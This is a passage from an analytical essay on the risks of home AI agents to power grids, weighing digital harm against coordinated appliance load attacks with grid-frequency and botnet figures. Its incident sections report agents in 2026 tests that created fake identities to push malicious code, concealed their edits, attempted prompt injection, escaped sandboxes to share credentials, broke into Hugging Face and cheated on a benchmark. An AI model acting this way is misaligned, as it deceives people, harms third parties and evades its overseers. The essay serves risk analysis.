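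Other research supports the general finding. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between forecasting errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different companies also share wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Using several suppliers would probably reduce the risk of homes acting together, but by less than if the suppliers' models failed independently.

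### Agents that share an energy reserve

All of that evidence concerns questions, forecasts and trades. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment on energy. Four copies of a model acted as neighbouring households, each with spare power by day, a need for power at night and a private battery. They could also draw on a shared reserve that replenished itself, fastest when it was half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone. They did not ask the agents to protect the reserve, and the agents could not communicate.

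GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when it could replenish as fast as the households needed, but drew it down too far when it could not. In the scarcest condition, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum the reserve could replenish, and by the fifth to seventh round the reserve had fallen below the level at which it recovered fastest. The households then needed more power from the main grid. A separate calculation showed that the households could have sustained the reserve by cutting some demand or sharing more of their daytime surplus.

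The harm came from four agents that each put their own household first. No attacker was involved, and none of the agents disobeyed its instructions. But every group consisted of four copies of one model in identical circumstances. Without mixed or human groups for comparison, the experiment can't show that sharing a model caused the problem, since people also overuse shared resources. The reserve also drained over several simulated days, which is very different from a jump in demand within a second. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that their model does not simulate power flows.

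### Differences between homes

One objection to the common-control argument is that real homes and agents vary widely. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested nine AI models as managers of a simulated home during power cuts. The agents worked through Home Assistant, free software that runs in millions of real homes. Each had to prepare for the cut, ration the stored power, and restore the devices afterwards.

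With the same basic instructions, the best model fixed 96% of the faults after the power came back and the worst fixed 20%. The models failed in different ways. One recognised that it should charge the car but wrongly decided that it had no tool to do it. Another turned off a fridge that the researchers labelled critical. A third marked a disconnected television plug as online, then used its own false entry as evidence that the plug worked. An attacker who wanted a thousand homes to do the same thing would face the same unreliability that the owners do.

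The same experiment hints at how agents might act together. Given four hours' warning of a power cut, three of the nine models charged the car much more than the default setting would have, adding 34% to 40% of a full battery instead of about 20%. After the researchers used an automatic method to improve the instructions, six models did so. Extra charging is sensible for one home, but a storm warning reaches a whole region, and many agents could respond by charging cars at the same time. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested one home at a time and did not examine this. Grid operators would see the same warning and have some time to prepare.

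Households also give their agents different permissions. One may let its agent control only the lights, while another includes the heating and the car. The number of appliances an attacker could switch therefore depends on these permissions as well as on the number of homes with a hijacked agent.

Confirmation steps are the most direct obstacle to hijacking agents one home at a time. If the owner has to approve each unusual action, a hidden instruction can't work silently. Brodt and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it, because people sometimes approve things by mistake. Confirmation is also inconvenient, and someone who buys an agent to charge the car cheaply overnight will probably approve the whole task in advance rather than be woken for permission.

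Confirmation gives less protection on the other two routes. An intruder in a manufacturer's cloud service can send commands directly to the appliances, bypassing the agent and its confirmation requests. And if many copies of a model schedule a task that their owners have already approved for the same hour, no single owner sees anything unusual to refuse.

### No simulation of hijacked agents on a grid

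No published study appears to have simulated the effect of hijacked home AI agents on a power grid. Research on AI and the grid has focused on other questions. For example, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion of damage, either by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting and sustaining a cascading blackout. It estimates that such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded grid cyberattack.

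The appliance simulations can substitute for the grid part of the missing study, but they don't show how many agents would obey a malicious instruction or how far apart in time they would act. Nassi and colleagues measured neither. Accounting for both would probably lower the estimate for agents hijacked through messages. An intruder in a vendor's service could avoid most of that reduction, so results from assistants hijacked through messages are a poor guide to that threat.

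## The view that digital harm is the larger danger

A household that lets an agent run the heating has probably given it other permissions too. An agent that answers messages and orders groceries needs an email account, a way to pay and a connection inside the home network. An attacker who hijacked many such agents might gain more, and sooner, from that access than from controlling the appliances.

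Some of the evidence on home devices supports this view. Most of the attacks that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated on Google's assistant were digital, and the robot vacuums that Azdoufal could reach would have been far more useful to a spy than to someone attacking the grid.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 are better evidence of what AI agents can do with only internet access. None involved household agents, and all began in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards turned off. No outside attacker directed the agents, so they were misaligned rather than hijacked.

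### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the source of internet traffic. They found that an AI agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project.

The agent's task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the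 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the people who decide which changes the software project accepts. It submitted its code, then created several fake identities to pressure one of those people into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files directly to real people and attempted prompt injection against other AI systems. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

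The attack failed because a human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. A home agent would have an advantage over Mythos 5 because it could already write from its owner's account to people who trust the owner, without having to invent anyone.

AISI partly blames its own test, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) said the model's behaviour matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, which is how a household would use a home agent.

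Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for that follow-up, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

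It is unclear whether newer models are safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved them, or they may have become better at recognising a test. By contrast, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

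### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model behind the agents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own, and confirmed the details in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

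OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another. During earlier training, though, agents had discovered they could leave notes for each other on a shared internal server and reach the internet through it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes. The security leaders handling the outage did not yet know what the notes were for. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to leave each other notes and reach the internet.

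Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes came from those 198.

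On 10 July, one agent found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face online and shared them with the other agents. Over the following weekend, agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and collected more credentials. They obtained some private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

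Most of the agents had already gotten the answer they needed by cheating. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grading program would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools. When it tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the intrusion until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the summer's incidents had different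 causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

### Comparing the two kinds of harm

The table compares what a fleet could do through accounts, data, money and network access with what it could do through appliances.

| Criterion | Digital access | Appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Agents needed before harm begins | One | Enough to exceed what the grid can absorb |
| Location | Matters little | The homes must share a grid, and their positions on it affect the result |
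| Speed | Hours to days in the 2026 incidents | Seconds |
| Repetition | Easy until someone revokes the access | Each attempt disturbs appliances that owners can see |
| Reversibility | Companies can replace passwords but can't recall copied data | Operators can restore power, though a system blackout may take days to reverse |
| Limits on the damage | Grows roughly with the number of households | Slight at first, then potentially everyone on the grid |
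| Evidence from real events | Several break-ins by AI agents, none of them home agents | Simulations and accidents, but no known attack through home appliances |

The best argument for this view is that a single agent can do digital harm, whereas an attack on the grid would need a fleet. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, separate from the one at AISI, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In each run, the agent worked alone. One, running on Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Another mistook a real company for the fictional target in its exercise because the names were similar, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

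A single home cannot noticeably affect a grid. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, a sudden rise in demand equal to about 822,000 air conditioners triggered no protection. An attacker who had hijacked agents in that many homes would already have access to each household's messages, and perhaps its payments. The attacker could steal from the first household without controlling any of the others.

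Location also affects the two threats differently. Azdoufal's vacuums were widely scattered, which would have diluted any effect on power grids but did not make the video less intrusive. Agents in different countries can still combine what they learn, as the OpenAI agents did from separate sandboxes.

Hijacked appliances could act faster, triggering load shedding within seconds, whereas the digital incidents took much longer. According to the news site The Decoder, the agents at Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. Defenders have more time to respond to a slower attack, but only if they know it is happening.

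A digital intrusion can continue unnoticed, which makes it easier to repeat than an attack on the grid. A stolen password works until someone changes it, and an agent can leave behind an account for the next agent to use, as happened in AISI's test. Shekari and colleagues pointed out that repeated attacks on the grid would probably expose the attacker.

Neither kind of harm is clearly harder to reverse. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials within days, but it could do nothing about data that someone had already copied. Banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, and a company with backups can restore deleted records. Operators can reverse load shedding much faster than a system blackout, but either may harm people in ways that restoring power does not undo.

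The case for digital harm as the larger danger is weakest on how severe the damage could get. Losses from theft grow roughly in proportion to the number of households, and spending limits or fraud checks restrict what an agent can take from each one. Harm through the grid is close to zero while reserves can cover the disturbance, but it rises steeply if protections start to fail, and it reaches people who have never used an AI agent. The damage from a week-long blackout on the scale of GovAI's benchmark would be hard to match by stealing from home accounts. Digital harm is therefore the larger danger in that it is more likely and would start sooner, but a system blackout, though unlikely, could still be worse.

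The incidents are also weaker evidence for the digital view than they appear. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic were running hacking tests, so the failures they found naturally involved hacking. Nobody has given thousands of agents control of real heaters and watched for misbehaviour on the same scale, which is partly why there is no appliance incident to report.

The agents in those tests also differed from home agents in ordinary use. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. It found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

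That reassurance applies more to misaligned agents than to hijacked ones. The filters are meant to detect hacking, but a hijacked home agent might not need to hack anything. Forwarding its owner's emails, paying a false invoice or turning up the heating would all look like its everyday work. Filters of this kind would therefore be a poor defence against a hijacked fleet, whether it was used for digital harm or to attack the grid.

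### What company safety frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that lists the dangers they test new models for. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for the same four kinds of weapon and for automated AI research, and listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating.

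None of these 2025 editions made control of home devices a category. That doesn't mean the companies had judged it harmless, because the frameworks mostly cover skills that would be dangerous if misused, and switching on a heater takes no unusual skill. The danger would come from how many heaters one party could switch, which depends on how widely people use a service and what they allow it to do. Testing a single model before release can't measure that. The cybersecurity categories would cover a model capable of breaking into a charger manufacturer's cloud service, but not an agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it.

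The companies' responses to the 2026 incidents have the same emphasis. OpenAI promised stricter isolation for its tests, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements throughout development. Anthropic added a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or goes out of bounds. In a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Such exercises are indirectly relevant to home agents, because a model that ignores the limits of its task in one setting might do so in another. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

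### When digital access reaches physical systems

Critics of this view can reply that digital and physical harm are hard to separate. An attacker with enough digital access might be able to affect the power supply without using anyone's appliances. The attacks in Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025 went through energy companies' own systems.

AI models are getting better at this kind of attack. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Utilities use such systems to operate equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. A simulated system may be easier to attack than a real one with staff watching it, and the result is weak evidence about home agents. An attacker with a sufficiently capable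 model could attempt such a break-in from a few rented computers, without hijacking any home agents.

Attackers could also disrupt the grid through data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and run computing jobs for customers over the internet. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, reported a warning in July that hackers could do this by hijacking the cloud accounts through which customers rent computing power. AI training can cause spikes in a data centre's energy consumption, so someone who controlled the computing would also control some of the demand. This would be a load-altering attack that uses hijacked cloud accounts instead of a botnet.

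The mechanism is plausible, but whether a spike in demand caused a blackout would depend on the size of the spike and on the grid's protections, as in the appliance studies. The accidental data-centre disconnections of 2024 barely moved the grid's frequency, although a rise in demand might strain local lines in ways that a drop does not. Few households have a cloud account that can rent enough computing to affect the grid. Companies hold most of the accounts that can, so a fleet of home agents would be useful to this attacker mainly for stealing a company's login.

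The reply therefore weakens the distinction between the threats, but it does not restore the case that appliances are the main danger. In all of these examples, the attacker or agent obtained credentials or access first, and any physical effect came later. A fleet's accounts could then be more dangerous to the grid than its heaters if they gave access to a utility's controls or a large cloud customer's systems. Defenders can also counter both threats by revoking stolen credentials, which stops their use against a bank account, a charger or a data centre.

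## How much power home AI agents could command

One hijacked agent can steal from its household, but disturbing a grid takes many, so the case for physical harm depends on how many megawatts a fleet could change at once. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this for home AI agents. It would have to multiply five quantities:

$$\text{power changed at once} = N \times d \times p \times f \times r$$

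Here $N$ is the number of households on one grid that have an agent, $d$ is the average number of high-power devices each agent may operate, and $p$ is the average power of such a device. The factor $f$ is the share of those devices that are free to change at that moment, and $r$ is the share of the free devices that respond together.

The number of devices that respond can be much smaller than the number of users. If half of the households had linked one suitable device, half of those devices were free to change, and half of the free ones responded in time, the fleet would change the power use of one device for every eight households.

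Technology companies publish some figures for $N$, and appliance makers publish the power ratings on which $p$ is based. There seem to be no published figures for $d$, $f$ or $r$ that concern AI agents, although virtual power plants provide indirect evidence about $f$ and $r$.

### Households with an agent

The clearest recent count is for Muse, Meta's personal agent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in about a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). This figure doesn't measure how many still use Muse or how many have connected it to anything in their homes.

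Amazon's Alexa+ is more obviously a home agent, but Amazon does not appear to have published a recent user total. The last explicit count is from 2025, when Dataconomy reported over one million users in an invitation-only programme, up from 100,000 that May. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon released Alexa+ to anyone with an Echo device that December. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* reported that it was available on millions of Echo speakers and displays by early 2026. Alexa+ presumably has far more than a million users now.

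Some published figures are much larger. An Amazon vice president said in January that 97% of the devices Amazon has ever shipped can support Alexa+, and Gülen (2026), in *Amazon: 97% of our devices are ready for Alexa+*, put total sales at more than 600 million. These figures count hardware that could run the assistant, including multiple speakers in one home and speakers that owners threw away years ago. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported Amazon's figure of more than 400 million users for Alexa for Shopping, which shares the Alexa name but is a different product from the assistant that runs the house.

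There seems to be no published count for Gemini for Home, Google's equivalent. Its potential reach is wide because the basic version of Gemini is free and works on some devices dating back to 2016 (Roepel, 2026, *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*).

### Appliances an agent can switch

The number of accounts doesn't show how many appliances agents could control, because an account's owner may have no connected devices, or only a few light bulbs. The brands Amazon names when describing what Alexa+ can control in the home are Philips Hue, which makes lights, and Roborock, which makes robot vacuums. A million lights or robot vacuums would affect a grid much less than a million water heaters.

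In most households, the thermostat is the most likely link between an AI agent and a large electrical load. Roepel notes that both Gemini and Alexa+ can change a smart thermostat's temperature. *The Next Big Power Plant May Be in Our Homes* (Wood, 2026) reports that more than a third of US homes with central air conditioning have a smart thermostat. But nobody appears to have published how many households have let an AI agent control a thermostat, a car charger or a battery, which is probably the most important missing number.

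A thermostat also gives an agent only indirect control. The agent changes the temperature setting, and the air conditioner starts only if the room is warmer than the new setting. Many air conditioners wait a few minutes between starts to protect the compressor.

Whether a device can change its power use depends on what it is already doing. A full battery can't take more charge. On a hot afternoon, most air conditioners are running and can only be turned off, while on a mild night most are off and can only be turned on. The share of devices that can change therefore varies with the weather and the hour, so a single average would not be very informative.

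### The 35-gigawatt estimate

Soltan and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the power behind home devices. They took a market research figure of 17.5 million North American homes with smart thermostats in 2018 and assumed that each thermostat controlled two air conditioners of 1,000 watts:

$$17.5\ \text{million} \times 2 \times 1\ \text{kilowatt} = 35\ \text{gigawatts}$$

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The calculation uses only the first three quantities in the formula at the start of this section, which amounts to setting the other two at 100%. It therefore assumes that every air conditioner is off and ready to start, and that all of them start together.

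Neither assumption is realistic, partly for reasons given in the same paper. The researchers acknowledge that most air conditioners are already on at the summer peak and that air conditioners start slowly. In winter the air conditioners are off and the thermostats control heating, but many North American homes heat with gas, so their thermostats control little electricity beyond a fan. For scale, the researchers compare the 35 gigawatts with the 2017 US winter peak of about 500 gigawatts. It is 7% of that peak, but it is a summer load.

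The 35-gigawatt estimate is also a total for all of North America. The continent has several grids that run separately, so only part of that total would affect any one grid.

Finally, one attacker would need to control every thermostat, regardless of manufacturer. Soltan and colleagues wrote that even a fraction of 35 gigawatts would be significant, and did not predict that an attacker would gain control of every thermostat. They noted that the operators of the Mirai botnet had gained access to about 600,000 devices within a few months. That is less than a twentieth of the number of homes in the calculation.

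Other omissions make the estimate too low. It excludes water heaters, ovens and air conditioners with their own internet connection, which the researchers say would raise the total considerably. A central air conditioner also typically draws more than the 2,000 watts they allowed per home. The forecast they used projected growth to 33 million homes with smart thermostats by 2020. (The count of homes is a little uncertain, since the axis of their graph refers to units shipped.) So 35 gigawatts is an upper bound only for the thermostats and air conditioners in the calculation, not for all connected appliances.

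In October 2026, Wood described a study by the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, for Everyday Electric, a virtual power plant company. The study estimates that American homes can currently offer utilities about 10 gigawatts of flexible demand at peak times, or 1.1% of peak demand. Raising the share to 4% would give 35 gigawatts.

Everyday Electric has an interest in a high figure for what homes could provide, so the estimate that they provide about 10 gigawatts today is more informative. Utilities and their partners reached that level with willing customers, payments and years of work, and it is less than a third of what Soltan and colleagues attributed to thermostats alone in 2018. An attacker could exceed it by also hijacking devices whose owners never joined a programme. Still, it suggests that multiplying the number of devices by their wattage overstates the power anyone can get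 from them.

Brattle also modelled a utility with one million residential customers and found that it could build a virtual power plant of 301 megawatts within five years. That averages about 300 watts per customer, including those who don't take part. The thermostat calculation assumed 2,000 watts for each home with a thermostat.

### What coordinated homes have delivered

Virtual power plants provide the best evidence of what happens when one company sends a command to many homes, because the results are measured. The largest recent examples come from California, where the solar company Sunrun and Tesla, which makes the Powerwall battery, coordinate home batteries.

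| Date | Occasion | Participants | Power delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | Scheduled test | Home batteries run by several companies | 535 MW on average over two hours |
| 9 September 2026 | Heat wave | More than 140,000 home batteries | 580 MW at peak, during a three-hour event |
| 6 October 2026 | High evening demand | More than 85,000 Powerwall owners and an unstated number of others | 745 MW, including over 600 MW from the Powerwalls |

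The 2025 figure comes from a Brattle analysis that Sunrun (2025) published, and North American Clean Energy's *Sunrun Dispatches a Record Amount of Energy to California’s Grid* describes the event as a test between 7 and 9 p.m. The later figures come from *Tesla and Sunrun's virtual power plant dispatch record 580 MW* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* (Lambert, 2026). The 2025 figure is an average, whereas *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) specifies that the September figure was peak power, so the growth between them is smaller than it looks.

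The participant counts also differ, because one counts batteries and another counts owners. Sunrun (2026) said in July that its 80,000 enrolled California households had more than 110,000 batteries. The two companies' totals also overlap because Sunrun installs many Powerwalls, and Lambert points out that both companies were claiming credit for largely the same batteries.

If home agents came to control many batteries, they would command more power per household than they would through thermostats. Lambert calculates that each Powerwall home supplied about 7 kilowatts during the October event, several times what Soltan and colleagues assumed for a home's air conditioning. A charged battery can also supply power whether or not anyone wants heating or cooling.

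These amounts of power are still modest for a whole state. California's demand peaked at 50,335 megawatts on 9 September, according to *California Grid Meets Highest Power Demand in Four Years Without Emergency Measures* (2026). The largest home battery event recorded up to then supplied a little more than 1% of that peak.

It is much less clear how fast the homes responded, because no measured response time appears to have been published for any of these events. One of the two state programmes behind the September event started automatically because the price set the day before had passed $200 per megawatt-hour. In the other, utilities called on the batteries as the heat wave peaked. Sunrun makes its California batteries available from 4 to 9 p.m. in summer and autumn, so the company can have them charged and waiting. The events show how much power tens of thousands of homes can supply over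 an evening, but not how much of it could arrive within the same second. The British grid batteries that respond in about a second measure the frequency themselves and need no command from a distant server, so their speed doesn't show how fast homes could respond to such a command.

In these events, the companies sent commands through their own control systems to batteries they had designed or enrolled for this purpose. An intruder in those systems could perhaps control a similar amount of power. An attacker who hijacked household agents one at a time, through messages, would probably control much less.

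Announcements of future capacity need more caution than records of past events. In June 2026, Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home (the earlier name of Everyday Electric) offered data centres and utilities more than 16 gigawatts of flexible capacity from home batteries and over 8 million thermostats and other devices. According to a footnote in the announcement (Sunrun, 2026), the companies counted the rated capacity of every installed battery and the heating and cooling demand that thermostats could potentially shift over one hour. The total is therefore more comparable to the 2018 thermostat estimate than to the 745 megawatts that homes delivered in October, and it covers many states on more than one grid. In Virginia, which has an unusual concentration of data centres, the companies said they had just over 300 megawatts ready to use.

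The capacity is growing quickly. Sunrun's California programme had 16,000 customers when it began in 2024 and five times as many two years later. In South Africa, the energy management company Plentify plans to combine more than 160,000 home battery systems (Colthorpe, 2026, *Plentify aggregates 2.7GWh of Deye home battery systems into virtual power plant*). The 2.7 gigawatt-hours in that title is stored energy, which determines how long the batteries could keep going. Physical leverage depends on how many megawatts they could deliver at once, which can't be worked out from that figure. Elsewhere the numbers are much smaller. An Australian event during a heat wave in late 2026 involved just over 7,000 home batteries, and Parkinson (2026), in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*, still called it the biggest deployment to date.

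### The size of real botnets

Criminals have repeatedly hijacked more devices than any of these virtual power plants contain. The operators of the Mirai botnet got into many of its 600,000 devices by trying easily guessed factory passwords.

Later botnets have been larger. In July 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which it said had infected more than 10 million devices running uncertified versions of Android, such as cheap TV boxes. The internet security company Cloudflare estimated that year that the Aisuru botnet had one to four million infected devices. In January 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported research by the security company Synthient on another botnet, Kimwolf, which had infected more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them Android TV boxes.

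Public descriptions of these botnets focus on TV boxes, routers and cameras, and do not identify significant numbers of heaters, air conditioners or car chargers. A TV box uses a few watts. The operators had little reason to seek out the larger appliances, because they make money by flooding websites with traffic, selling access to other people's internet connections and faking clicks on advertisements. A cheap box with a good connection is more useful for these purposes than a water heater.

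The table sets these counts beside those from virtual power plants, agents and the grid simulations.

| Published count | What it refers to | High-power devices? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 85,000 | Powerwall owners in the October 2026 event | Yes |
| Over 140,000 | Home batteries in the September 2026 event | Yes |
| 210,000 | Air conditioners in Soltan and colleagues' Polish simulation | Yes, by assumption |
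| About 600,000 | Devices in Mirai | Very few, if any |
| About 822,000 | Air conditioners in Huang and colleagues' 1% rise, which triggered no protection | Yes, by assumption |
| Over 2 million | Devices in Kimwolf | Mostly TV boxes |
| 2.5 to 9.8 million | Infected computers in Dabrowski and colleagues' estimate | Mostly computers, with some thermostats |
| Over 8 million | Air conditioners in Huang and colleagues' 10% rise, which caused load shedding | Yes, by assumption |
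| Over 8 million | Thermostats and other devices that Renew Home manages | Many control heating or cooling |
| Over 10 million | Devices in BadBox 2.0 | Mostly TV boxes and similar electronics |
| Over 10 million | People with Muse accounts | Unknown |

The botnets have at least as many devices as several of the simulated attacks, but most of these devices use little power and are spread across many countries.

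AI agents could weaken one of these limits. An Echo speaker uses about as little electricity as a TV box, but its assistant may have permission to change the heating. As households connect more appliances to agents, the power rating of the devices in a botnet will become a worse guide to the demand its operators could influence. The size of this gap depends on the number of connected appliances, which the companies that run the agents could count and publish.

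## How large a sudden change real grids absorb

Californian homes supplied 745 megawatts on one evening in October 2026. If a fleet of that size changed its power use all at once, the effect would depend on how large a sudden change the grid's operator had prepared for. A first measure of that preparation is the largest failure the operator plans for the grid to survive.

### The failures operators plan for

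Britain's grid operator, NESO, is preparing for the loss of 1,800 megawatts in a single failure. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) uses that figure because future sites, such as the Hinkley Point C nuclear station, will raise the largest possible loss.

NESO derived its new minimum for inertia from the same figure. It wants frequency to change by no more than 0.5 hertz per second after such a loss. Rearranging the formula for the initial rate of change gives the energy that the remaining machines must store:

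$$\frac{1{,}800 \times 50}{2 \times 0.5} = 90{,}000\ \text{megawatt-seconds}$$

The failed unit would take about 12,000 megawatt-seconds of its own with it, so the grid needs 102,000 beforehand.

The comparable figures are 3,000 megawatts for continental Europe and at least 2,700 megawatts for Texas. They come from research papers published in 2017 and 2019, so the operators' current values may differ.

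A grid can absorb a larger loss than it plans for without failing or even cutting off customers. NESO aims to keep frequency above 49.2 hertz after any single failure it covers, and load shedding starts at 48.8 hertz. It calculates that frequency would fall that far only after a loss of at least 2,000 megawatts, even with inertia at the new minimum. A nationwide outage caused by frequency falling too fast would take a far larger loss than NESO plans for or has ever recorded.

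NESO also makes some deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that frequency is already down to 49.85 hertz when the failure happens, so some of the fast response is already in use. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), frequency is at 49.9 hertz or higher about 90% of the time. If a failure began at 49.9 hertz, the operator would have 357 megawatts more response available than it assumes.

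Simultaneous failures are harder to plan for. On 14 March 2025, three British generating units stopped almost simultaneously, removing about 1,800 megawatts. NESO had once assumed that coinciding losses on that scale would happen every 20 years. After reviewing incidents from 2019 to 2024, it changed the estimate to about once every 16 months. Such a large revision is a reason to be careful with official probabilities for rare events, including even rarer events whose estimates have not yet been revised.

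The March 2025 failure caused no load shedding, but conditions were favourable. Frequency started above 50 hertz, and inertia was more than twice the minimum then in force. NESO simulated the same failure with low inertia and a starting frequency of 49.85 hertz. Frequency stayed above 49.2 hertz but had difficulty recovering to 49.5 hertz within a minute, and operators would have had to call on further reserves.

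### A sudden rise in demand on a British model

All of those figures describe lost generation. Maksud and Lakshminarayana instead tested a sudden rise in demand, using NESO's public 36-zone model of the British transmission network. The model has about 40,000 megawatts of demand and 76 conventional generators running. They made the rise larger until frequency fell to the level at which load shedding begins.

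Without batteries, the threshold was about 1,030 megawatts. Each megawatt of fast-responding batteries raised it by roughly one megawatt, to about 1,430 with 400 megawatts of batteries, about 1,540 with 500, and about 1,630 with 600.

When the simulated grid reached the threshold, a single stage of load shedding disconnected 5% of demand, which was enough to contain the disturbance without a blackout. Frequency then settled between about 49.4 and 49.9 hertz in every case.

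Both thresholds are well below the 2,000 megawatts in NESO's calculation. The amount of fast response probably explains much of the difference. NESO secures around 2,000 megawatts of it at any one time, four times as much as in the simulation, although that total appears to include services that respond to high frequency as well as low.

Low inertia is a less likely explanation. The researchers gave every conventional generator the same inertia constant (stored energy relative to the machine's rating). The paper's rates of frequency change would be impossibly fast in the unit it gives, but they make sense in hertz per second. In that unit, the results without batteries imply about 134,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, which is above Britain's new minimum.

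The model is also dated, because NESO built it from a 2013 planning document, written when coal stations still supplied much of Britain's power. The country closed its last coal station in 2024. The simulation held inertia constant, but real inertia varies with the weather and the time of day. NESO recorded 276,000 megawatt-seconds during the March 2025 failure and 172,000 during another in December 2023.

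The researchers also placed the whole rise in one zone, but an accident involving home agents would probably spread it more widely. NESO's own calculation can't show how much this matters, because it treats the whole country as one spinning mass with no zones.

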